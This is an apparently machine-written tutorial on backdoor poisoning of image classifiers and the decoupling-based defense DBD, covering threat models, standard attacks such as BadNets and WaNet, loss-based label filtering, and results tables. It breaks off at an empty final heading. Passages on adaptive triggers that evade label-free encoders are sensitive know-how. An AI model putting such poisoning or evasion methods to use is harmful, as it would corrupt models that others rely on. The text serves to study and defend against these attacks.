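# Learning features without labels to keep backdoors out of a classifier

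## Poisoned training sets and the learning methods involved

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set of many thousands of pictures, each labelled with its class. Most organisations get at least some of these pictures from the web, paid contractors or public collections, and anyone who supplies some of them gains a little influence over the finished classifier.

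In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters a small part of the training set so that the classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing, the target label, whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. This hidden rule is the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early example in *BadNets*. They trained detectors of American traffic signs on data in which some stop signs had a small sticker and were labeled "speed limit". The detectors then read more than 90 percent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, against 90.0 percent for a detector trained on unaltered data, so a routine accuracy check would have given little reason for suspicion.

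One family of defenses relies on the fact that the hidden rule depends on labels. These methods first learn the pictures' visual features without using labels. They then accept only the labels that fit those features and keep training on the remaining pictures as unlabeled data. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work with a three-stage method called decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD).

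### Who controls what

A security claim depends on its threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender can each do and know. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can change the training set freely but cannot change the network's structure, the training objective or any other part of the training code. The defender has full control over how training is run but does not know which samples, if any, the attacker has altered.

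Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this partial control. Under full control, the attacker trains the model and delivers it to the victim, as in the traffic-sign example, where Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources the training. That customer can inspect or repair the model but cannot protect the training, because the attacker runs it.

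An attacker who controls only part of the training set can still plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an insider in a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. With about 50 altered pictures in a face-recognition set of some 600,000, they created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who has no insider and instead leaves pictures on the Internet, hoping that someone assembling a dataset will collect them.

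Attackers also differ in what they know. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network's architecture and training procedure, because most projects use the same standard ones. An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the poison to get past it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that only about 58 percent of the proposed defenses had been tested against one. A good score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore rather weak evidence that a defense would stop an adaptive attacker.

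Papers also differ in how much data they assume the defender knows to be clean. Huang and colleagues assume none. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes ten verified pictures per class, or a hundred for a ten-class problem.

### Altered samples and how to score an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Abad and colleagues found that 1 and 5 percent are the most common rates in the literature. At 5 percent, an attacker alters 2,500 pictures in a training set of 50,000, far more than the 50 face pictures the insider needed.

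In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of other classes and changes their labels to the target label. A person looking through the data could spot the resulting errors, such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. If the attacker posts poisoned pictures on the web and the person who collects them writes the labels, only a clean-label attack is possible.

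Poisoning rates for the two kinds of attack are hard to compare because a clean-label attacker can alter only pictures in the target class. Huang and colleagues poison a quarter of the target class in a ten-class dataset, or 2.5 percent of the whole dataset. Abad and colleagues point out that with a hundred equal classes, poisoning every picture in the target class gives a rate of only 1 percent.

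Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. If f is the classifier, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target label and y the true class of picture x, then

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

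Without the condition after the bar, pictures that belong to the attacker's target class would count as successes. With ten equally common classes, a classifier with no backdoor would then have an ASR of about 10 percent. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, omit the condition from their formula, so an ASR of 10 percent can indicate a surviving backdoor when the condition is included and no backdoor when it is left out.

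ASR and clean accuracy need to be read together. Huang and colleagues tried a training method that adds random noise to limit how much the model can learn from any single sample. Against a patch trigger, it cut the ASR from 100 to 14.56 percent, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.92 to 44.24 percent. Even so, Abad and colleagues found that fewer than half of the defense papers in their review reported clean accuracy.

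### The standard attacks and datasets

The same five attacks recur in almost every test of these defenses.

BadNets, introduced in the paper of the same name, stamps a small fixed patch onto the image. Huang and colleagues use a two-by-two-pixel patch in their tests on small images. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image faintly into the whole of the first. A common choice is a cartoon cat at one-tenth strength.

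WaNet warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. In a test reported in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), people trying to tell warped pictures from genuine ones erred in 28 percent of cases, compared with at most 7.7 percent for four earlier attacks. The input-aware attack (IAB), introduced in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), trains a second network to produce a different trigger for every picture, and a trigger made for one picture generally does nothing on another. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues is the standard clean-label attack. It makes pictures of the target class harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the model learns to rely on the trigger.

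WaNet and IAB began as full-control attacks, in which the attacker also ran the training. To test training-time defenses against them, researchers have to convert them into altered datasets, which does not always work well. On a set of larger photographs, Huang and colleagues found that a warp as coarse as the original reached an ASR of only 6.87 percent. A much finer warp reached 96.22 percent, but its settings lie outside the range that Nguyen and Tran described as almost invisible. The version of WaNet in a results table is therefore not always the one that fooled human judges.

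The datasets are few too.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same kind of picture, finer classes | 100 | 50,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,252 |
| ImageNet subset of Huang and colleagues | Photographs, 224 by 224 pixels | 30 | 38,939 |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs | 1,000 | over 1 million |

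Other authors choose different subsets of ImageNet, so two results "on ImageNet" may come from different pictures. According to Abad and colleagues, over 73 percent of defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler collection of handwritten digits, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) is one of the papers that include a setup with 1,000 classes.

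### Encoder, head and three ways of learning

A classifying network has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which many papers call the backbone or feature extractor, contains nearly all the layers and turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The head is a small classifier, often a single layer, that turns the features into a score for each class. The features are the head's only input, so two pictures with nearly the same features receive nearly the same scores.

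There are several ways to train these parts, which differ in how much they use labels. Suppose someone wants to learn the birds of a region from a box of photographs, each with the species name on the back. A prankster has put a small red sticker on the front of some of the sparrow photographs and changed the name on the back to "heron".

In supervised learning, the ordinary method, the learner looks at the front, guesses, turns the photograph over and corrects the guess. For a network this means finding the weights w that make the sum

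Σ L( f_w(x_i), y_i )

as small as possible over all samples, where x_i is a picture, y_i its label and L a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Encoder and head change together, and both depend on what is on the back. Our learner will soon notice that a red sticker means "heron", since that rule is easier than anything to do with beaks.

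Self-supervised learning trains the encoder on the photographs without their labels. SimCLR, the method that Huang and colleagues use, makes two versions of each photograph by random cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blurring. It trains the encoder to give the two versions similar features and versions of different photographs dissimilar ones. Training now minimises Σ L(x_i; w_e), where w_e stands for the encoder's weights and the labels y_i no longer appear. After enough training, the encoder can group similar birds without knowing their names. When this step comes before training the head, it is called self-supervised pretraining. The false label "heron" can do no harm during pretraining, but the red sticker is still visible in the photograph, and nothing in the procedure prevents the encoder from grouping photographs by sticker.

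Semi-supervised learning turns over some of the photographs and leaves the rest face up. The learner studies the names it has, guesses the others by resemblance, and uses the more confident guesses as further lessons. Such a guess is a pseudo-label. Gao and colleagues write the general form as a sum of two losses,

L = Σ L_s(x, y) + λ Σ L_u(x),

where the first sum runs over the labeled samples, the second over the unlabeled ones, and the number λ sets how much the second counts. Methods differ mainly in L_u, which may for instance reward the network for giving the same answer to two altered versions of one picture. For a defender the attraction is obvious: a stickered sparrow can still teach the learner something about sparrows, provided nobody reads its back. Everything then hangs on which backs to read.

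### Before, during or after training

Abad and colleagues sort backdoor defenses by whether they act before, during or after training. Nearly 60 percent of the defenses they reviewed work on a trained model, and 33 percent act during training. The small remainder includes those that only clean the data beforehand.

The most natural idea is to filter the training set beforehand. Turner and colleagues tried a simple version on 50,000 pictures, 100 of which carried a dirty-label poison. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to identify the pictures with the least plausible labels. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious pictures were poisoned. That is enough to alert a careful inspector, but an automatic filter that deleted only those 300 would have left about 80 poisoned pictures in place, and ordinary training would have offered no further protection.

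Someone who receives a finished model can only repair it. Some repair methods remove neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and others reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to ignore it. Both kinds usually need clean data. In their comparison, Gao and colleagues gave two such methods 5 percent of the clean training set, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, while their own training-time method used 100.

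A training-time defense can revise which samples it treats as poisoned as the model improves. Not all such defenses remove labels; anti-backdoor learning, for example, sets aside a few samples that the model fits suspiciously early and later trains the model to unlearn them. When a defense only withholds labels, however, a false alarm does little harm, because the clean image stays in the training set without its label. Huang and colleagues therefore aim to keep as few poisoned samples as possible among the labeled ones, even if many clean samples lose their labels, and do not try to separate the two groups exactly.

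## The link between trigger and label

A defense that withholds labels leaves every trigger in the training set. It can work only if the backdoor comes from the false labels and not from the triggers by themselves. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A network learns a dirty-label backdoor because the trigger predicts the target label.
2. An encoder trained without labels places a triggered picture near other pictures of its true class.
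3. A simple head on such features fits the false labels badly, so a high loss exposes them.
4. Training on the exposed pictures without their labels does not bring the backdoor back.

If all four conditions hold, the defender gets a classifier that has learned from every picture and ignores the trigger. A different kind of attack threatens each condition.

### Why the network learns the trigger

When a picture of a dog carries a small patch and the label "airplane", only the patch predicts the label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that networks learned poisoned samples much faster than clean ones, and learned them even faster when the attack was stronger.

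Turner and colleagues showed how much the false label matters. With false labels, patching about 75 pictures in CIFAR-10, or 0.15 percent of the training set, was enough for a very effective backdoor. When they put the patch only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, even 1,250 patched pictures raised the ASR above 50 percent for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network that can recognise an airplane by its wings gains little accuracy in training from learning the patch as well.

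Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, give a short derivation for a linear classifier. Each class s has a list of weights w_s, and its score for a picture x is w_s · x. The attacker adds a trigger Δ to a picture of class s and labels it t. Suppose training ends with every label ahead of its rivals by a margin of at least τ. For the poisoned picture this means

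(w_t − w_s) · (x + Δ) ≥ τ.

Suppose also that the classifier still recognises the original picture by the same margin:

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ.

Adding the two lines cancels the picture and leaves

(w_t − w_s) · Δ ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to contribute τ to cancel the evidence for the dog and another τ to make the target label win. Wang and colleagues say only that this "loosely suggests" a stronger tie between trigger and target label than between a dog's features and "dog". Both figures are lower bounds, and deep networks are not linear. The paper also includes a heat map of one triggered test picture, which shows a poisoned deep network relying on the trigger and ignoring the rest.

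This premise fails for clean-label attacks, because they contain no false label to remove. The label-consistent attack relies on pictures that are hard to recognise, whereas *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that shifts the features strongly enough for the network to learn it alongside the picture's own content. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that, under defenses that withhold labels, the model can therefore learn the trigger as part of what the target class looks like.

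### The 2022 feature plots

Huang and colleagues based their defense on four plots. They made two poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, one with BadNets and one with the label-consistent attack. They trained a network by supervised learning and an encoder with SimCLR on each version, then plotted the features with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a plane.

After supervised training, the poisoned pictures formed a separate cluster under both attacks. After SimCLR they did not, and according to the caption they lay close to clean pictures of their true class. The poisoned pictures look sparser in the SimCLR plots partly because those plots include only 30 percent of them, while the supervised plots include them all. Both kinds of plot include a tenth of the clean pictures.

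Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Supervised training draws together pictures with the same label, and the trigger is what the poisoned pictures have in common. SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it can't connect the trigger to one, and its random changes to each picture also damage the trigger.

Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) later plotted SimCLR features with UMAP, a similar method, in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*. They too found the pictures poisoned by BadNets among their original classes.

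The label-consistent plot is harder to interpret. All the poisoned pictures in that attack come from one class, so they would lie together if they were near their true class. Yet in an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe them as separated into "different areas", and suggest that the attack's small distortions make the pictures resemble other classes to a network, though not to a person. In the 2024 plot of the same attack, the poisoned pictures sit away from all the clean data. This may be because that experiment used a larger trigger, repeated in all four corners, and a tenth as many passes of SimCLR training. In both plots, the caption's description fits the label-consistent attack much less well than it fits BadNets.

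Supervised training does not always produce a separate cluster of triggered pictures. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) describes adaptive attacks that suppress the cluster by poisoning very few pictures and adding triggered pictures with correct labels. Such attacks mainly hurt detectors that search a trained classifier for clusters. A defense built on label-free features can work without the cluster, as long as the features of a triggered dog picture lie among those of other dogs.

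An attacker can counter this defence in two ways. One is to make the encoder learn the trigger, as *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) did by pasting it onto pictures of a single class. *DEFUSE* (2026) lists several later attacks of this kind. The other is to design a trigger that pushes a picture's features towards the target class.

Wang and colleagues tested the second approach against their own defense, which compares each label with the labels of the nearest pictures in SimCLR's feature space. Their attacker had the whole training set and trained a substitute for the defender's encoder. After the defense, the ASR was 9.1 percent with a 3×3-pixel patch tuned on that substitute and 33.4 percent with an 11×11-pixel patch. One success in three is a poor result for a defense, although Wang and colleagues call this robust.

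In 2024, Sabolić and colleagues tried a comparable attack with a trigger spread over the whole picture, and their defense held the ASR to 0.27 percent. They suspect that a trigger strong enough to move the features also makes the triggered pictures resemble one another, so they stand out as a group. Unlike a comparison with neighbours, their defense searches for such groups.

### What a flat plot cannot show

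The plots reduce hundreds of features per picture to two numbers. They show fairly well which pictures are close neighbours, but they are unreliable for judging how far apart two clusters are and can hide a small difference shared by every triggered picture.

Such a difference matters because a head can put a large weight on any single feature, rather than classifying a picture by its neighbours. Suppose that two clean pictures of dogs typically lie at a distance of 1 from each other, and that the trigger adds 0.1 to a feature that hardly varies among clean pictures. The distance from a triggered dog to a typical clean dog is then √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005, a change too small to see on the plot. But a head with a weight of 100 on that feature adds 10 points to the score for "airplane" whenever the trigger is present.

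Measuring distances among all the features avoids the distortion of the plot, but it still doesn't show whether a head could find the trigger. Sabolić and colleagues measured these distances in 2024 for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Adding the trigger moved a picture's features much less than the usual distance between two pictures of the same class, which supports the claim about neighbours.

A classifier trained on features learned without labels can sometimes still learn the link between trigger and label. In the 2025 paper that introduced VIBE, a defense that estimates the true labels, Sabolić and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a large encoder that others had pretrained. On CIFAR-100 poisoned with BadNets, the attack success rate against this classifier was 66.6 percent.

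### How a false label shows up as a high loss

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class. Suppose an attacker poisons 5 percent of each class, with "airplane" as the target label. Then 250 dog pictures contain the trigger and are labeled "airplane", while the other 4,750 keep the label "dog".

Suppose first that the features do not reveal the trigger. To the head all 5,000 pictures are simply dogs, and it has to give them the same answer. If p is the probability it assigns to "dog", its total cross-entropy loss on them is

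−4,750 ln p − 250 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.95. The best head therefore says 95 percent dog and 5 percent airplane. A clean dog's loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and a poisoned dog's loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A defender who sorts the pictures by loss finds the false labels at the top.

The gap depends on the share q of dog images that the attacker has poisoned. The two losses are −ln(1 − q) and −ln q.

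| Share of dogs poisoned | Loss of a clean dog | Loss of a poisoned dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If this explanation is right, an attacker who poisons fewer images is easier to catch, as long as the trigger doesn't show up in the features. In a 2024 result consistent with this, Sabolić and colleagues used BadNets to poison only 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10, and DBD, which sorts images by loss in this way, held the attack success rate to 2.45 percent.

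Now suppose that one feature does reveal the trigger. The head can use a dog's ordinary features to put "dog" 5 points ahead of "airplane", and use the trigger to add 10 points to "airplane". This is the earlier derivation with τ = 5. The head then classifies a clean dog as a dog by 5 points and a triggered dog as an airplane by 5 points. Counting only these two classes, both have a loss of ln(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, so the gap between them is gone. Larger weights push both losses toward zero. Sorting by loss no longer helps the defender separate poisoned images from clean ones, and the head itself contains the backdoor.

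Even a partial failure would be serious. If the feature revealed the trigger in only one poisoned picture in ten, 25 dog pictures with the trigger would fit their false label almost perfectly. Across the nine classes other than airplanes, there would be 225 such pictures, three times the roughly 75 that Turner and colleagues needed for an effective backdoor in ordinary training.

How long the head trains also matters. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so a head is slow to build a large weight on a faint feature. Huang and colleagues train theirs for only ten passes through the data. The half of the training set with the lowest loss then contained just 8 of the 2,500 BadNets samples. This is strong evidence that the loss separates poisoned samples from clean ones, but it doesn't show whether the features hid the trigger or training ended before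 the head learned to use it.

Neighbour voting avoids this uncertainty because it learns no weights. Wang and colleagues took a vote on each picture's class among its 2,500 nearest neighbours in SimCLR's feature space and rejected the picture if its label disagreed with the result. In CIFAR-10, this rejected 11 percent of the clean pictures and about 97 percent of the 1,000 BadNets samples, which means that most triggered pictures lay among neighbours that contradicted their false label.

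High loss is a weaker sign of poisoning when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. Huang and colleagues looked at the 375 pictures with the highest loss among those labeled as the target class. Under BadNets and WaNet all of them were poisoned, and under Blend about 98 percent were. Under the label-consistent attack, which keeps labels correct, 43 percent were poisoned, compared with a quarter of the whole class. The poisoned pictures were still overrepresented, probably because their distortions make them fit their class poorly.

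### Whether the backdoor can return without the labels

After removing the suspicious labels, the defender usually lets the model guess new ones. If the model guesses "dog" for a picture of a dog that contains the trigger, further training on that picture teaches it that the trigger doesn't affect the label. This is better than leaving the picture out.

When Wang and colleagues used their filter alone, it missed about 32 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures, which was enough to give a classifier trained on the remaining data an attack success rate of 68.9 percent. When they also gave the rejected pictures new labels, wherever the neighbours agreed strongly enough, the rate fell to 4.2 percent.

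If the model guesses "airplane" instead, the defender has reintroduced the false label. This happens when the model has learned the backdoor before it starts guessing. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, the model learns the backdoor early when the trigger is strong, and its pseudo-labels for the poisoned pictures then match the false labels they were meant to check.

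Sorting the data repeatedly can make the error grow. A few poisoned pictures enter the trusted pool, the model learns a little of the backdoor from them, more poisoned pictures then fit their labels, and the next sorting lets those in as well. Wang and colleagues think this probably explains a failure they observed in DBD, although they did not test the explanation separately. When the trigger was a faint checkerboard over the whole picture, DBD held the ASR to 0.7 percent with 1,000 poisoned pictures, but the ASR rose to nearly 100 percent as they added more.

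Huang and colleagues had reported that DBD still worked with 20 percent of the training set poisoned, twice the highest rate in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the amount of poison cannot be the whole explanation. The kind of trigger probably matters too, since a pattern that covers the whole picture survives cropping better than a small patch does.

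## Decoupled training in three stages

DBD splits ordinary training into three steps. It first trains the encoder without labels, then uses a small head to rank the labels by how well they fit the encoder's features, and finally trains the whole network with only the better-fitting half of the labels. Huang and colleagues use the same defense settings against every attack, so a defender doesn't have to guess what kind of trigger the data contain. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) runs DBD as a baseline with its default settings because DBD has no attack-specific ones.

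### Pretraining the encoder

The first step uses SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues' *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR makes two randomly altered views of each picture in a batch of N, for 2N views in total. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the encoder's features for each view into another list of numbers, z. SimCLR discards the projection head after pretraining.

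The training loss compares these lists by their cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For views i and j of the same picture the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The full name is normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy, or NT-Xent. It is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a matching task: given one view, pick out its partner. Huang and colleagues use batches of 512 pictures, so each view has one partner among 1,023 candidates. An encoder that finds all the candidates equally similar has a loss of ln 1,023, or about 6.9, and training lowers it from there.

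The encoder can use anything that stays the same in both views to match them, so the random changes largely determine what it learns. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and that a network could match them by colour alone without learning anything about the objects, so they also distort the colours. Increasing the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the resulting ImageNet features from 59.6 to 63.2 percent, but made supervised training slightly worse.

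A trigger could become the same kind of shortcut. Cropping will often remove a small corner patch from one view and leave it in the other, and the loss then rewards features that ignore the patch. Only the colour distortion and the blur help against a pattern that covers the whole picture. Huang and colleagues' argument that the random changes protect the encoder is therefore much more convincing for a patch than for an overlay.

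DBD trains its encoder for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, while the encoder behind the 2022 feature plots trained for 1,000. Huang and colleagues shortened the training to save computation because they thought it more important for the encoder to be free of the trigger than to be very good.

### Ranking the labels

DBD then freezes the encoder and trains the head for ten epochs on all the pictures and their labels, including the false ones. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced for datasets with ordinary labeling mistakes.

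Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ q_k ln p_k, where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and q_k is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the rest. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a reverse term that swaps the two, −Σ p_k ln q_k. Since ln 0 is infinite, the method replaces it with a negative constant A. The labeled class drops out because ln 1 = 0, and the reverse term becomes −A(1 − p), where p is the probability of the given label. The whole loss is

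L = α(−ln p) + β(−A)(1 − p).

Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 1. Wang, Ma and colleagues used the same weights on CIFAR-10, with A = −4.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for the given label shows the effect on false labels. Its size measures how strongly a sample pulls the head toward its label. This size is 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.1(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) for the symmetric loss with these constants.

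| Probability p of the given label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Under cross-entropy, the samples whose labels look least plausible influence the head most, so it keeps shifting toward false labels. The symmetric loss greatly reduces their influence.

In the earlier example, 250 of the 5,000 dog pictures were poisoned and the features hid the trigger. Cross-entropy gave losses of about 0.05 for a clean picture and 3.0 for a poisoned one. Minimising the symmetric loss instead raises the probability of "dog" from 95 to 99.9 percent. The losses become about 0.006 for a clean picture and 4.7 for a poisoned one, so their ratio grows from about 60 to more than 800. Both methods give the falsely labelled pictures the highest losses in this idealised case, but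 the wider gap is useful in real data, where some clean pictures are hard to recognise and also have fairly high losses.

The table also shows that the symmetric loss pulls hardest when p is near one half. If the trigger shows clearly enough in the features to raise p for a false label to that level, the head will learn the backdoor faster with the symmetric loss than with cross-entropy. Wang, Ma and colleagues proved that the reverse term tolerates false labels, within certain limits on their number, but the proof assumes that mistakes depend at most on a picture's class. A dirty-label attack meets that assumption only as long as the trigger doesn't show in the features.

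After the ten epochs, DBD keeps the labels for the half of the training set with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 this trusted half has 25,000 pictures. A random half would include about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, but Huang and colleagues counted 8 in the trusted half under BadNets, 6 under Blend and 38 under WaNet.

They compared this with two older filters that use a supervised network's features to find poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures, which searches each class for pictures with unusual features, discarded 15,000 pictures but left 1,186 BadNets and 2,400 WaNet samples. Activation clustering, which divides each class into groups, removed every BadNets and Blend sample but no WaNet samples. DBD did well on all three attacks, partly because it can safely reject far more clean labels than a filter that deletes pictures.

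### How much of the data to keep

Huang and colleagues consider the share of labels they keep to be the only important setting. When they varied it, the attack success rate stayed near zero, and accuracy remained fairly high even with only 30 percent of the labels. They warn that keeping a very large share could let in enough poisoned pictures to recreate the backdoor.

The paper's own counts suggest that the warning applies well before the defender runs out of clean pictures. Among the pictures with the target label, the 2,250 with the highest loss included about 1,580 of the 2,500 BadNets samples. The other 920 or so had lower loss than the roughly 670 clean pictures in that group. Nearly all of those 920 lay outside the lowest-loss half, so keeping only that half avoided them. A defender who kept 90 percent to use more labels would probably admit many of them.

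### Fine-tuning the whole network

The last step unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network for another 190 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 80 on the ImageNet subset, using a semi-supervised method called MixMatch. After every epoch, DBD recomputes the losses and selects a new trusted half.

This lets a clean picture regain its label once the network has learned to recognise it. Poisoned pictures can also regain their labels, because the encoder is no longer frozen and can learn the trigger. During fine-tuning, the defense therefore depends much more on keeping the number of trusted poisoned labels low.

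The 38 WaNet pictures left in the trusted half could in theory have been enough to plant a backdoor. They made up 0.15 percent of that half, and Turner and colleagues needed to poison only that share of the training set to plant an effective backdoor with a patch. Yet DBD's final ASR against WaNet was 0.39 percent. A faint warp is probably harder to learn than a patch. The suspect half also contained nearly 2,500 other warped pictures, and correct guesses of their labels worked against the backdoor.

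### Results from 2022

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on data in which 5 percent of the pictures were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy with DBD | ASR without defense | ASR with DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
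| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23% | 80.99% | 90.49% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 82.07% | 81.63% | 95.57% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98% | 82.05% | 96.22% | 0.33% |

The ASR was below 2 percent in every case, and most of these figures are about as low as they can get. A classifier with 92.41 percent accuracy misclassifies 7.59 percent of ordinary pictures. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the classifier mistakenly gives the target label to about 0.8 percent of the pictures from other classes. An ASR of 0.96 percent is therefore close to what a classifier with no backdoor would have.

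Accuracy falls a little more than Huang and colleagues say. They put the loss under dirty-label attacks below 2 percent, but their results show losses of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose in two cases and fell in one, each time by about a point or less, and a point is only 15 of the 1,500 test pictures.

The code release, SCLBD's *DBD*, lists a similar ASR for BadNets, 0.88 percent. For Blend it lists 0.31 percent, compared with 1.73 percent in the paper, so a difference of about a point between two good defenses probably means little.

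Changing the BadNets patch also made little difference. Huang and colleagues moved it to five positions and varied its size from one pixel to four by four, and the ASR stayed between 0.51 and 1.41 percent. In a test on face photographs of 30 people with a different network, DBD kept the ASR below 0.2 percent for all three attacks. Huang and colleagues also reported low rates for the label-consistent attack, which raises separate questions because its labels are correct.

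DBD achieved this without any images verified as clean. Neural Cleanse, which repairs a finished model by reconstructing the trigger, used 5 percent of the clean training data. It cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.33 percent for BadNets but left it at 98.52 percent for WaNet.

### Which parts do the work

Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DBD on CIFAR-10 to find out what each step contributes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

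| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.92 / 100 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.29 / 98.64 |
| DBD with a supervised encoder | 93.66 / 100 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 81.91 / 98.40 |
| Frozen label-free encoder, head trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 80.29 / 9.48 |
| The same, with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.15 / 7.08 |
| The same, with further head training on the trusted half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 78.51 / 5.87 |
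| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.20 / 0.39 |

The supervised-encoder version of DBD replaces the label-free pretraining with supervised training and keeps everything else. The defense fails completely. The encoder has already learned the trigger, so the poisoned pictures get low losses and DBD treats them as clean.

Training a head on a frozen label-free encoder is enough on its own to remove most of the backdoor, even though the head trains on every false label. Accuracy falls to about 82 percent because the encoder never adapts to the classes. With the symmetric loss, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5 to 7 percent. If errors were spread evenly, a classifier with 82 percent accuracy would assign the target label to about 2 percent of the pictures by accident. The head has therefore probably learned a little of the trigger, unless the target class receives more than its share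 of the errors.

Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy halves the ASR for Blend and barely changes it for BadNets. No version combines ordinary cross-entropy with the full fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show whether the final result depends on the symmetric loss. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the symmetric loss with two other losses designed for false labels, the ASR of full DBD stayed at or below 1.51 percent.

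Training the head further on only the trusted half, without the suspect pictures, lowers the attack success rate somewhat but also lowers accuracy by about three points. The trusted half has low loss because it consists mostly of pictures that the head already classifies well, so the head learns less from it.

Full DBD adds fine-tuning, which raises accuracy by about 13 points and brings the ASR below 2 percent. But the encoder starts to learn again at the same time as the suspect pictures return without their labels, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. Fine-tuning the whole network on the trusted half alone would have separated them, but Huang and colleagues did not run that experiment.

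SimCLR can be replaced with other self-supervised methods. With MoCo-V2 and BYOL, the ASR ranged from 0.24 to 1.30 percent under the three dirty-label attacks, and accuracy stayed between 91 and 93 percent. Like SimCLR, both methods train on randomly altered views of each picture, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen with weaker augmentation.

### A trigger designed against the encoder

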